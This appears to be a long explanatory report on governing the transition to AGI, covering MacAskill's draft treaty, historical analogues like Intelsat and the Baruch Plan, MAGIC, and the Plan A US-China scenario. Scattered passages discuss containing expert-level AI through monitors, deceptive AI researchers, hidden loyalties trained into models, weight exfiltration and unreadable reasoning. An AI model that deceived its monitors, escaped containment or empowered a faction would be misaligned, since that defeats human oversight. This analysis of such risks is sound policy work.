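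The AGI would also need to know what counts as a good answer. If it served a company's board, it would presumably look for the future that best suited the board. If the board asked what would be best for humanity, the AGI would face the same choices as Yudkowsky's designers about whose wishes count, and the board could still reject its answer.

Duvenaud gives an example of how this could go wrong inside a government. Officials put a slightly superhuman AGI to work. Some want it to care about world peace, while others want it to put their own country first. The AGI ends up with muddled instructions, which factions compete to rewrite. Eventually it focuses on growing one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalized.

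He is also unsure whether loyal AI advisers would resolve conflicts between groups. AGI diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or they might help each side find cleverer ways to commit to threats. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about the people taking the advice. It describes humans as bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and bad at noticing this. It therefore argues that they need to spend a long time correcting these flaws before they build such AI, even if the AI would sincerely help them think.

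### Allies, rivals and policymakers

People may also keep quiet about the future they want because naming it would start a fight. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's starting goals. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and sincerely fearing they would get it wrong. Neither he nor the programmers could persuade the other to adopt their values, but each might advise the other to include all of humanity, since that was the best advice the other might take.

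A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argued that people agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve. An alliance formed to prevent extinction could include socialists, libertarians and members of several religions, and it might break up if it had to describe an ideal future. A rival state would have even more reason for alarm if the plan described a future without that state's system of government.

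This is a good reason not to announce a final goal, but saying nothing may not calm anyone. A rival that doesn't know what the winner intends will have to guess, and a cautious government will assume something bad. A promise not to do certain things, such as overthrow other governments, would be more reassuring. Allies could also agree on it more easily, for the reason the commenter gave.

Speculating about the far future can also damage a writer's credibility. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander says the AI Futures Project kept space governance out of the main text of Plan A, its recommended scenario, because the team feared that policymakers in Washington would be "weirded out" by details such as which kind of auction should allocate galaxies. Alexander wrote a small part of Plan A, but he says his post isn't an official account.

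In this case, the team had done the work but put it in an epilogue and a supplement. That may be sensible for any one report meant for officials. But almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system, so MacAskill describes choices about who owns them as "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen". If every author moves these choices to a supplement, the officials who might have to make them may never think about them.

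### Deferring is also deciding

Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Even programmers who wanted no special influence would have to choose a method for finding out what humanity wanted, and different methods might lead to different futures.

Whoever governs a long reflection could also shape its result. Suppose three groups of equal size are choosing between futures A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they vote on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results without cheating. A government in charge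 for thousands of years would also influence what people learned and which groups grew.

There is still a good case for deferral, because binding choices made in ignorance could be worse. Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have been horrified by interracial marriage. If they could have locked in their own values, they might have prevented both. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that many utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look like dystopias, and he expects the same of any that people design today.

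But he doesn't think this justifies muddling through. Solving the most urgent problems one at a time doesn't help anyone decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and the outcome would then depend on markets and rivalry between states. He suggests aiming for a "viatopia", a society that is on track for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is, much as a teenager can get a good education before knowing what career to choose. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, and others might allow much more change while people deliberate.

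MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of options, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. It also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so somebody would have to enforce them. He doesn't say in this essay who should.

Not knowing what future would be best is a much weaker excuse for leaving this out. A planner can leave open whether people should ever settle another galaxy and still specify who would command the AI in the meantime, how others could remove them, and which irreversible steps they must not take. The planner might choose badly, but if nobody chooses, the project that builds AGI first will be in command by default.

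### Research since 2025

Duvenaud and his colleagues tried to get more people working on these questions. On 14 July 2025 they held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, with support from the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which described the event in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. The main question was what kinds of society could last once AGI existed, and whether people would do well in them.

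The talks, which Duvenaud lists in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, mostly dealt with parts of the problem. Joe Carlsmith asked whether good people could compete with "locusts", his name for beings that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and suggested that they might live together as parents and children do. Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states could settle into an equilibrium that preserved their citizens' welfare.

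That exchange affects the case for the single-project plan. If competition makes states neglect their people, a single winner might treat people better, provided it wanted to. That argument for a single winner is weaker if two states can compete without neglecting their people.

Afterwards Duvenaud still hadn't heard a plausible account of how the world would keep respecting human interests after AGI. He wrote that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also doubts that property rights would hold, and discusses how they could erode after AGI in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover with David Duvenaud*.

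Duvenaud thought experts should speculate more, and guessed that they held back because speculating looked amateurish. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He also feared that a workshop full of experts would make outsiders think somebody had the problem under control. He and his colleagues announced a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego, on culture, economics and governance after AGI.

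MacAskill's essays have since given the field some vocabulary and a list of things to work on, including rights for AI systems and the ownership of space. Plan A goes further, with a year-by-year account up to 2040 and more than a dozen supplements. Yet even Plan A, the most detailed of these plans, leaves part of the answer to AI. Once its superintelligences arrive, they solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved and help human governments decide what to do with the stars. Alexander presents Plan A as a minimum standard and suggests that people ask anyone with a different AI policy where they think it will all end up.

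## What could an international project settle in advance?

William MacAskill has drafted a treaty that would fix who controls AGI, and for how long, before anyone builds it. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which proposes that several governments jointly run a project to build AGI and then superintelligence. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. He gives them anyway because governments might set up such a project in a hurry after a sudden change in political opinion, and they would probably do it better if they started from a detailed design.

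He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites.

### The draft treaty

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China is more likely to join later. Other countries could become non-founding members, and so could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

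A country's votes would depend on its share of the project. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent for countries "in good standing" and offer the remaining 23 per cent for sale in stages. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, limits on the rules it follows, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty.

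The two-thirds voting rule is weaker than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold only 77 per cent of the shares. The United States, with 52 per cent, would have 67.5 per cent of the countries' shares, enough to meet the threshold alone unless the treaty counted the companies' non-voting shares in the total. Only the need for six founders' support would then restrain it. MacAskill's proposal includes that requirement, but his draft treaty omits it.

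Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual calculations) without the project's approval, and to let inspectors check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project itself would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts that because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop and start without losing its lead, and he thinks time is most valuable once AI systems can do much of the safety research.

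Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member knows one other point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key, but one member alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, finding the key takes six points, and five members who pooled theirs would still learn nothing about it.

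Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had neither trained models above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. Those in good standing could buy access to some of the project's AI and would receive a share of the profits. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give outsiders a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

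Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a moral reason for sharing the benefits this widely. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. They think that in a very rich world, it matters most that her share not be zero, since even a tiny fraction of such wealth could transform her life.

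The value of the reserved tenth would depend on the profits. If the project made $10 trillion a year, a tenth would be about $125 a year for each person on Earth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017 for 5 per cent of world output to give everyone $40,000 a year.

All these arrangements would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

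### Why not one person, one vote?

The shares would fix each founder's voting power, which may seem undemocratic. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar take seriously the possibility that the project becomes a de facto world government, and they defend fixed votes. They argue that if votes depended on population, a country might be able to gain them very quickly after AGI by creating digital people or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children.

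Suppose three countries with 100 million, 60 million and 40 million citizens share a project and give every citizen one vote. The smallest country has 20 per cent of the votes. It then creates a million digital citizens, who double their number every month by copying themselves. After seven months there are 128 million, and the country has 168 million of the 328 million votes, a majority. Its rivals could respond by copying their own citizens, and power would go to whichever country could afford the most computers.

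Bostrom and colleagues describe three uncomfortable ways a democracy could respond. It could deny equal votes to some people, limit the creation of new people, or let the rich buy influence by creating voters. One version of the first option would make votes hereditary. Anyone who created a new person would split their own vote with that person, so a family's total would never grow. Fixed national votes do the same for countries. In the example, the smallest country would keep its 20 per cent however many citizens it created.

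MacAskill and Hadshar also reject giving each country one vote, because around a hundred small countries would then have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. They would weight votes to reflect differences between countries, but they admit that weights fixed today could become very unfair as populations change, which they give as another reason to make the arrangement temporary.

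Fixed national votes don't stop factions within a country from gaining power by creating voters. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar pointed out that whichever faction grew its population fastest could take over a democracy, and with it the country's votes in the project. Each member would therefore need its own rules about who may create voters, but the draft treaty doesn't require them.

### Intelsat

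The original Intelsat is MacAskill's best evidence that governments could agree to something like this quickly. He and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One of their proposals was a global satellite network, which he announced in May. In August 1962, Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries.

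The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share. It chose to share because it wanted to win over developing countries and thought that imposing a network alone would look bad. It also worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served only rich countries.

In August 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. The agreements also guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some of the Europeans had to agree.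 On some matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so the United States could then outvote Europe with the support of those three countries. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited part of the world in 1969. Negotiations for permanent agreements began the same year. The agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and required COMSAT to hand over management of the system to Intelsat by 1979. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until its members privatised it in 2001.

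The United States did eventually give up its majority, but it had expected its technological dominance to fade anyway, and it had already used its early control to choose the kind of satellite it wanted. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is growing. An intelligence explosion could leave its allies with far less bargaining power when the permanent talks begin than they had when they signed the interim treaty.

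MacAskill's draft also doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. Any amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block new terms and carry on under the old ones. If the treaty made the project's right to train or run its models expire at the deadline, the United States would have a reason to negotiate, provided someone could still force the project to stop.

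### The Baruch Plan

Intelsat's founders were allies sharing a technology that none of them feared. In 1946, by contrast, the United States tried to bring its main rival into a project to control the atomic bomb.

That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its proposal. They concluded that inspections alone wouldn't work, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), and proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority's controls were in place. The scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

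The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had added penalties for violators, and wanted to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to escape them. A few days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

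The two plans differed over who had to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to a foreign authority and stop trying to build a bomb while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two countries expected very different things from an agreement and had conflicting interests around the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that some of the plan's supporters were cynical, and that officials mostly acted without a clear strategy. Even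 so, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

An AI treaty might be even harder than a nuclear one. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies do most AI development, that knowledge of the technology is widespread, and that inspectors can check nuclear materials more easily than AI. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government that agreed to stay behind in AI could therefore be giving up more. But the United States and China trade with each other and know far more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

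Signore Galilei suggests that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities without owning the world's uranium. That is a reasonable lesson for slowing the spread of AI, but partial measures didn't stop the superpowers' nuclear arms race.

### MAGIC and CERN

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a project that would be open to every country and would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, and members would track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that broke the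 rules. Members would lower the limit as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

MAGIC would put safety ahead of speed. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones whose behaviour it could prove safe. It would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and it would stop and wait if it couldn't prove those safe. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for medicine. Members could share these cheaply, which would give poorer countries a reason to join.

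CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common model for such proposals. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it and the fusion project ITER as places that control a technology by concentrating the equipment for it. CERN's machines are unique because they are expensive and earn no profit, so nobody had to ban rival colliders. In contrast, several companies are already racing to build AGI. An AGI project would also have to keep secret much of what CERN would publish.

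| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others can buy shares | Any country that signs | Mostly European states |
| Voting | By share, with 52% for the United States | Not specified | One vote per member state |
| Who may do the work | The project; others only below 10²⁷ FLOP or with permission | Only MAGIC above the limit | Anyone who can pay for the equipment |
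| Benefits | Profits by investment, and a tenth for countries in good standing | Equitable shares for all members | Published research |
| Control of the technology | Model split among founders, with kill switches | One highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore | Shared machines at one laboratory |
| Duration | Five years after AGI, or 2045 if sooner | No end date | No end date |

The proposal for MAGIC is more detailed about stopping dangerous AI than about who would govern the project. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, expects "world leaders and AI experts" to decide when further development is safe, but they may disagree. If each country had one vote, small states could outvote the ones that owned nearly all the chips. If each large state had a veto, any of them could keep the project frozen. Hausenloy and his co-authors say they leave aside whether the plan is politically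 feasible. MacAskill's plan is much less fair to most of humanity, but it specifies who would win a vote.

### Would the United States join?

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks it wouldn't accept less. In return for some limits on its power, it would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its best scientists might also be more willing to work for an international project than for a national one. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. With 52 per cent of a project that size, the United States would pay about $520 billion.

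The other founders could also put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chip-making machines or threaten to sell them to China. Allies could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could start their own project, as European governments did when they backed Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill would like them to form a bloc before they approach Washington so they could bargain together.

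How well this works depends on what American leaders believe. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they may want to share the costs, but allies are unlikely to risk a trade war over it. If they expect an intelligence explosion, allies may be desperate enough to carry out their threats. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in that case, although he considers the case less likely. But these leaders would also have the most to gain from going alone. They would join an international project only if they feared sabotage, the loss of essential parts or their own successors more than they valued complete control.

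### Who would enforce the treaty?

MacAskill worries that the United States might take over the data centres once the project had built AGI. The kill switches and the divided model are meant to prevent this. He concedes that the United States may refuse to let other countries hold kill switches for the whole project, and mentions a milder version, where each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their shares, the eight allies could destroy about 22% of them, and the United States would keep the rest.

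Under the stronger version, a leader might shut the project down recklessly or under threat. If any one of nine leaders could shut it down, and each had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so for those reasons, the chance of such a shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year. Requiring several leaders to agree would reduce this risk but make it easier for the United States to act before they did. Dividing the encrypted model protects it only in storage. To use the model, a data centre would normally have to decrypt it, and whoever controlled the building might then be able to copy it.

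The draft treaty also suggests that the project's AI shouldn't be loyal to any single country or person, and changing that rule would be a major decision. Like the safeguards against a coup, this rule would protect the other members only if they could check the AI's training for themselves.

MacAskill and Hadshar list as an open question whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

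MacAskill has separately proposed a global convention that would settle more before power shifted. Under this plan, from Forethought, a panel of experts would announce when an intelligence explosion was about to begin, ideally while other countries could still threaten to withhold equipment or retaliate. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for a month and host talks on treaties about AI, weapons, space resources and the protection of democracy. Any country that verifiably paused could send delegates.

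He considers the objection that these treaties would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. He answers that it might choose to keep its word, or that the treaties could require further AI development to go through an international project. The second answer depends on enforcing the project's own rules, and Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work. The convention's timing is still better than the draft treaty's, which lets members put off permanent arrangements until five years after AGI, when an intelligence explosion might be long over.

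### Would leaving China out restart the race?

MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder. If China bought the whole 23 per cent on offer and received its part of the reserved tenth, it would have about 24 per cent of the votes. It would still need allies to reach the third needed to block a major decision, which the United States could do alone. To join, China would have to stop training frontier models and accept that others could declare it out of good standing. Its leaders might see the offer as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, as a demand to give up their own programme at once in exchange for promises from a rival that kept its advantage.

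MacAskill lists the risk of racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage of his plan compared with one led by the United Nations. The benefits and assurances for outsiders are meant to reduce that risk, but China's leaders would probably care less about their country's share of the profits than about staying in power.

Global membership would make the project more legitimate, because everyone would bear the risk. Hausenloy and colleagues also argue that a moratorium works better the more countries take part. Countries have a self-interested reason to join, too, if they agree before they know who will win the race to AGI. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. But a government that is confident of winning has less reason to join.

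MacAskill and Hadshar reply that pressing for a global democracy might drive the United States to go alone, because it would have to give up so much power. A UN project could also stall in the Security Council, and would give authoritarian governments more say over superintelligence. Opening the research to every country would make theft easier. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which many countries enforce the moratorium but only carefully selected scientists do the most advanced research. China could then help verify that nobody was cheating without getting a copy of the model, though it would still want a say in what the project built.

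### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. But he worries that it would be slow, bureaucratic and unlike anything governments have tried, and that it could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Davidson and Hadshar's doubts about merging AI projects also apply, since this plan would merge projects from several countries.

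He has become less confident in the proposal since he first wrote it. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now thinks it more likely that a software intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If so, the first project would be less likely to become a world government, and a monopoly would improve safety less. Governments would then be accepting the dangers of concentrated power to prevent a less likely disaster.

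## Could rival states develop AGI under a joint agreement?

MacAskill's international project would still be a single project. Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is meant to avoid a single project. Under the plan, the United States and China let their companies keep building AI, inspect each other's data centres, and agree on how fast the technology may advance.

Plan A is a story in which a deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would race and build it in 2030. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the story has America's leaders choose wisely throughout to show what wise choices might achieve. Every other government behaves as the authors expect it would in reality, which includes cheating when it would benefit from doing so.

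### Finding the chips

The plan relies on controlling chips because they are much easier to track than ideas. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, and all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments would let the factories sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the other's factories.

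The two countries would also have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records would help inspectors trace the rest. The paper estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of all chips. The owners would then move them to licensed sites, where both countries could monitor their use.

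Developers would need a year or two to prepare the monitoring equipment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. In the scenario, the two governments stop all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, before the full inspection system is in place.

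### The hidden project

The scenario assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world's computing power equals about 200 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and companies use about half of it for AI research. The hidden Chinese project, beneath a hydroelectric power station, has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. That would be 1.5 per cent of China's chips if China owned a sixth of the world's total. The project would need more than ten years to build superintelligence.

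The deal halts the visible projects about a year short of superintelligence. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to do that last year of work, because it has so little computing power. The visible projects have 200 times as much for research. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, the hidden project works about 14 times more slowly and needs about 14 years. If speed rises only with the cube root, it needs about six years. Plan A's own model is more detailed, but it also relies on an assumption about how much computing power matters. *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about hidden projects.

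Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a hidden project to move faster should worry even more about a race. If a small cluster of chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal easier to enforce. If research required few chips, the world would need a deal most, but cheating would also be easiest.

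### Publishing the research

Inspectors need to know what people are doing with the chips as well as where the chips are. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, recommends "total research transparency", under which companies would publish nearly all their research as they did it. They could train new models only in special research data centres. Other data centres would run approved models for customers, who could keep most of their conversations private. The weights would stay secret, but anyone could look up the code and the records of experiments, or rent chips in a research centre and test the newest models.

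To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the research centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second, or about 32 terabytes a year. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a thief could send it out in 12 days. Scott Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but at that speed this is true only of a very large model. The thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the bandwidth and hide the weights in files that anyone could examine, and those obstacles may matter more than the limit.

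Open research would help the hidden project too. By the supplement's very rough estimates, 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent even if researchers could not leave the site or send anything out.

The proposal accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than hidden projects. Officials who regulate a secretive company have to rely on its staff to explain the technology. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could point out what the staff had missed or left out. Insiders would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because both governments and the public could follow every step of its training.

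Companies would also have less reason to race. Many researchers value AI systems that reason in readable English, because people can check the reasoning. Each company still has a reason to explore methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor does so first. If every company could see that no one else was exploring these methods, and any advantage would spread to competitors at once, they could all avoid them. According to the supplement, however, openness might also discourage some useful work, since a company might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass it.

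### A ceiling that both countries raise

Once the inspections work, the two countries set a limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Existing companies keep training and selling models, which people everywhere can use. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they have no real vote.

In the mid-2030s, both countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts. The authors think people could contain such systems even if alignment had partly failed. Guards would search everyone who entered or left the data centres, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour, and human monitors would investigate their reports. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the expert-level systems would have to work out how to align one before anyone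 built it.

Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years on their own. He thinks a billion AI researchers, each working 100 times faster than a person, could plausibly do it in a few years, provided they were aligned and weren't deceiving anyone. People would therefore need a fairly good solution to alignment before they could trust the AI to find a better one. Rodriguez and Cox point out that the pause can continue indefinitely if the research fails.

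*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nate Soares, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks that perhaps nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would probably press on anyway. But he thinks Plan A could help by producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether.

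Life would still change very quickly during the slowdown. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid jobs. The government would pay every citizen a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme falls in prices. The parties would restrict AI-assisted growth to zones they could all monitor, so that neither country could outgrow the other or disguise weapons development as industry.

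thezvi finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Slower growth could still make the deal harder to keep. Part of Alexander's case for Plan A is that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy everyone, including people who would otherwise want to go faster.

### Why the delay has to end

More time would help alignment researchers, but the authors don't want the delay to last for generations. They worry most that the deal would collapse. Alexander points to the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but had expired by 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If an AI deal had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years and an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty.

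A long delay gives a hidden project time to succeed. Better chips and algorithms would make cheating harder to detect, as they would under any ban. Waiting would also postpone any help that advanced AI might give in preventing disasters such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

Alexander thinks better technology and these other dangers leave a few decades. The more urgent deadline of ten or twenty years depends on two uncertain assumptions about how long the deal would last and how fast a hidden project would work. Two countries that profited from a deal might become more committed to it over time. The authors also expect lie detectors and other new technology to make them very confident by 2040 that no hidden project exists. If so, one of their reasons for hurrying would disappear just when they plan to hand over power.

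Some readers would prefer an indefinite halt, called Plan S. Kokotajlo agrees that people should choose Plan S if they are very afraid that regulators will approve something dangerous.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A could leave the world in more danger than before if it failed halfway. Companies would keep adding chips while the rules stopped them from using the chips for an intelligence explosion. If the rules collapsed, they could all start one at once, a problem Davidson calls "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says that companies a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

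*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, considers a case in which the plan creates the danger it is meant to prevent. Without a deal, a shortage of computing power might have ruled out a software-driven intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction might have been only 10 per cent. The chips that companies added during the deal could then make such an explosion possible. The team's suggestions for further work on *Plan A* include a version that would mainly limit the number of chips instead of progress in algorithms. This would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power to fuel an explosion, but also less for the economic growth that makes the deal attractive.

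In the main plan, each country can destroy the other's new data centres. The new chips might need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. The countries could also build in places where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres, but the staff would probably destroy the chips first.

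Davidson doubts that the threat of destroying each other's chips would deter cheating as nuclear weapons deter attack. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it might tolerate the cheating instead. Kokotajlo replies that the loss should be large, because otherwise governments might destroy data centres over a tariff. He argues that a large loss would lead them to do it only to prevent something worse.

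The threat would become less believable as the plan succeeded. Suppose the United States would lose 100 if China came to dominate it and 30 if both countries destroyed their new data centres. It should carry out the threat if it thinks China's cheating has more than a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination. Ten years later, when AI does most of the work, the United States might lose 70 if the data centres were destroyed. China could then cheat much more before the United States had good reason to respond.

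### Ideas that spread

Plan A restricts large computers but asks researchers to publish what they learn. One commenter on LessWrong thinks this could be fatal, because researchers who can talk freely will probably find an algorithm that makes modest hardware dangerous, and once they publish it, nobody can take it back. The commenter would punish people for sharing such discoveries.

Others replied that most new algorithms are useful only on very large computers. The countries in the scenario also steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new methods, and companies have less reason to look for methods they can't keep to themselves. The commenter wasn't convinced, because some people make discoveries without expecting to profit from keeping them secret. Researchers at Google, for example, freely published the design behind today's language models.

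The pause may be hard to maintain. In the LessWrong comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one reader expected that millions of AI systems as good as the top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. Another asked who would produce it, since all research on legal computers would be regulated and visible to everyone. That reply assumes that regulators would recognise dangerous research.

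Publishing the research makes it more likely that somebody will notice a danger, but officials still have to act on the warning, and they might not. A LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a training dataset that seemed only to make its AI more pleasant to use. In this scenario, academics suspect that the dataset has also made the AI more intelligent, but the usual tests don't show this. The American regulator hears about it while also dealing with complaints about bias in a European model and the harm that an ocean data centre is doing to fish. A participant in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* said that officials can have the evidence and still explain it away. Kokotajlo says poor decisions by regulators are his team's biggest worry.

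### Would the governments agree?

Proponents of Plan A think China might accept a joint agreement because it shares the United States' worries and is behind in the race. An enforced tie would improve China's position, which is also why many Americans would oppose it. American officials would have to believe that winning the race is dangerous even for the winner, which is harder if they doubt that superintelligence is coming. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a defender of the plan traced most of the disagreement to whether superintelligence is real.

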